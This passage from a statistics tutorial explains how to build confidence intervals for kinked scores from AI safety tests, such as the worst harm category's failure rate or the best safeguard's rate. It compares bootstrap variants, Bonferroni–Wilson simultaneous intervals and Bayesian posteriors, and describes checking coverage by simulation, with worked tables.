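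In effect, the numerical method multiplies each resample's deviations from the observed rates by a factor, computes the score, and divides the change in the score by the same factor. With n = 200 and ε = n^(−1/4), this factor is 3.76. Suppose the score is the maximum of two category rates, observed at 6% and 8%, and a resample gives 9% and 7%. Under the ordinary bootstrap, the score rises by one percentage point. The numerical method moves the rates to 17.3% and 4.2%, so the maximum rises by 9.3 points, which scales down to 2.5. This is closer to the three-point rise that the same deviations would produce if the categories were tied.

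The numerical method has a practical advantage over the m-out-of-n bootstrap because it resamples all 200 prompts, and so has about 12 failures per category instead of one. For the five categories, the same step size gives 3.5% to 8.8%.

Neither slope method works for a verdict, because a verdict has no slope where it jumps. Near-ties also remain a problem, but for convex scores, which include the maximum, only the upper confidence limit lacks a guarantee. Hong and Li prove that the lower limit for these scores has at least its stated coverage in large samples, whether or not the rates are tied. In their simulations of a score with one kink, using eleven true values at different distances from the kink, the lower limits were reliable throughout, but equal-tailed intervals fell far below 95% coverage at intermediate distances.

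For the worst category, the upper limit, which shows how bad the failure rate might be, is therefore unreliable. The guarantee is reversed for a minimum, so the method gives a reliable upper limit for the best safeguard's failure rate.

### Carrying simultaneous intervals through the score

The simplest approach avoids resampling the score altogether.

1. Compute an interval for each of the K underlying rates at a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/K. This is the Bonferroni correction.
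2. Consider every combination of rates inside those intervals.
3. Report the lowest and highest scores that the combinations produce.

With five categories, each interval has 99% confidence. The chance that at least one interval misses its true rate is at most 5 × 1%, even if the errors are related, as when several models answer the same prompts. Whenever all five intervals contain their true rates, the reported range contains the true score. This holds even if the score has kinks or jumps. *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* mentions that such projection methods are valid under almost no assumptions but may be quite conservative.

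For a maximum, the tester only needs the largest lower end and the largest upper end:

| Unsafe responses in 200 | Observed rate | 99% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4% | 1.7% to 9.3% |
| 10 | 5% | 2.3% to 10.6% |
| 12 | 6% | 2.9% to 11.9% |
| 14 | 7% | 3.6% to 13.2% |
| 16 | 8% | 4.3% to 14.4% |
| Highest true rate | | 4.3% to 14.4% |

The interval is 10.1 points wide. An ordinary 95% Wilson interval for the top category alone, 5.0% to 12.6%, is 7.6 points wide, but it does not correct for the tester having picked that category for its high rate. The correction widens the interval by about a third. This increase grows slowly with the number of categories, to about 43% for ten and 78% for 100.

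Most of this extra width is avoidable, because the upper limit for a maximum needs no correction. That limit can be too low only if the truly worst category's own upper limit is too low, a single event with a 2.5% chance. The lower limit needs the correction because any of the five categories could push it too high. Using ordinary 95% intervals for the upper end and 99% intervals for the lower end gives an interval of 4.3% to 12.6%, only 9% wider than the interval for the top category alone.

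For the best of several safeguards, the correction applies to the upper limit instead. If the five counts came from five safeguards, the best one's ordinary upper limit would be 7.7%, but the corrected upper limit for the lowest true rate would be 9.3%. A developer who reports only the best safeguard should use the higher figure.

The absolute gap between two models depends only on their signed difference, so its interval needs no Bonferroni correction. In the earlier comparison of 510 and 490 failures in 5,000 prompts each, the interval for the signed difference was −0.8 to 1.6 points, so the interval for the absolute gap is 0 to 1.6 points.

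The tester can rank one category above another only if the data separate them. Comparing all ten pairs directly can detect smaller differences than checking whether the five intervals overlap. With equal standard errors, two 99% intervals stop overlapping when the observed rates are 5.2 standard errors apart, while corrected intervals for the ten differences exclude zero at 4.0. In the example, the highest and lowest categories are four percentage points apart, or about two standard errors, so every category could have any rank from first to fifth.

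### Do Bayesian intervals avoid the problem?

A Bayesian tester would draw each category's rate from its posterior distribution, record the highest, and repeat. With uniform priors, the 95% interval for the highest of the five rates is about 6.6% to 12.9%. This interval excludes 6%, even though data like these would often occur if all five categories had a true rate of 6%.

Kitagawa, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2019), in *Posterior Distribution of Nondifferentiable Functions*, prove that this similarity to the bootstrap holds generally for scores that are locally Lipschitz, meaning that near the true rates, the score changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the rates. This includes maxima, minima and absolute gaps, but not verdicts. If the bootstrap and the posterior both describe the underlying rates correctly in large samples, their distributions of the score also agree in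 large samples. They also show that when a bootstrap interval has low coverage at a kink, the matching Bayesian interval does too, provided the percentiles of the two distributions are close.

If the true rates came from the prior, 95% of the Bayesian intervals would still contain the true maximum. But independent uniform priors make exact ties impossible and near-ties rare, whereas a well-trained model may have similar failure rates in many categories. A prior that favors similar rates would lower the estimates for categories with high observed rates and reduce the bias. With a fixed number of categories, this benefit fades as the number of prompts grows, unless the prior gives exact ties a positive probability, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

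### Checking coverage by simulation

A tester can check any of these methods before relying on it.

1. Choose several plausible sets of true rates. Include one with all categories tied at the pooled rate (6% in the example), some with one category ahead by one, two and three standard errors, and, for a verdict, one exactly at the pass mark.
2. For each set, simulate a complete test with the same numbers of prompts and attempts, and the same correlation between attempts on a prompt.
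3. Compute the interval exactly as for the real data, including any data-based choice of m, κ or ε.
4. Record whether the interval contains the true score and, if not, on which side it misses.
5. Repeat at least 2,000 times, which gives a standard error of about half a percentage point when coverage is 95%.
6. Judge the method by its lowest coverage across the sets.

Simulating only from the observed rates, a common shortcut, can hide the problem. Observed rates are usually more spread out than the true ones, so the simulated categories may have a clearer leader than the real ones. The tester should also try slightly different true rates, because counts are whole numbers and coverage can jump from one rate to the next. With five categories tied at 6%, the Bonferroni–Wilson interval has 95.4% coverage for the maximum. With all five at 5.75%, coverage is 94.2%, slightly below target because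 Wilson intervals are approximate. Using Clopper–Pearson intervals instead would keep coverage at 95% or more.

Checking only the case of an exact tie would be just as misleading. The table below gives large-sample coverage for the highest of five rates when one category leads, the other four are tied, and all standard errors are equal. The m-out-of-n column assumes a very small m/n. The last column uses the corrected lower limit and the ordinary upper limit.

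| True lead, in standard errors | m-out-of-n bootstrap | Simultaneous intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 97.5% |
| 1 | 77% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 56% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 52% | 98.2% |

The m-out-of-n bootstrap looks perfect when categories tie for worst, where the ordinary percentile interval has only 31% coverage. It fails when the worst category is modestly worse than the next, and its coverage recovers only when that gap is large compared with the noise in a resample of m prompts.
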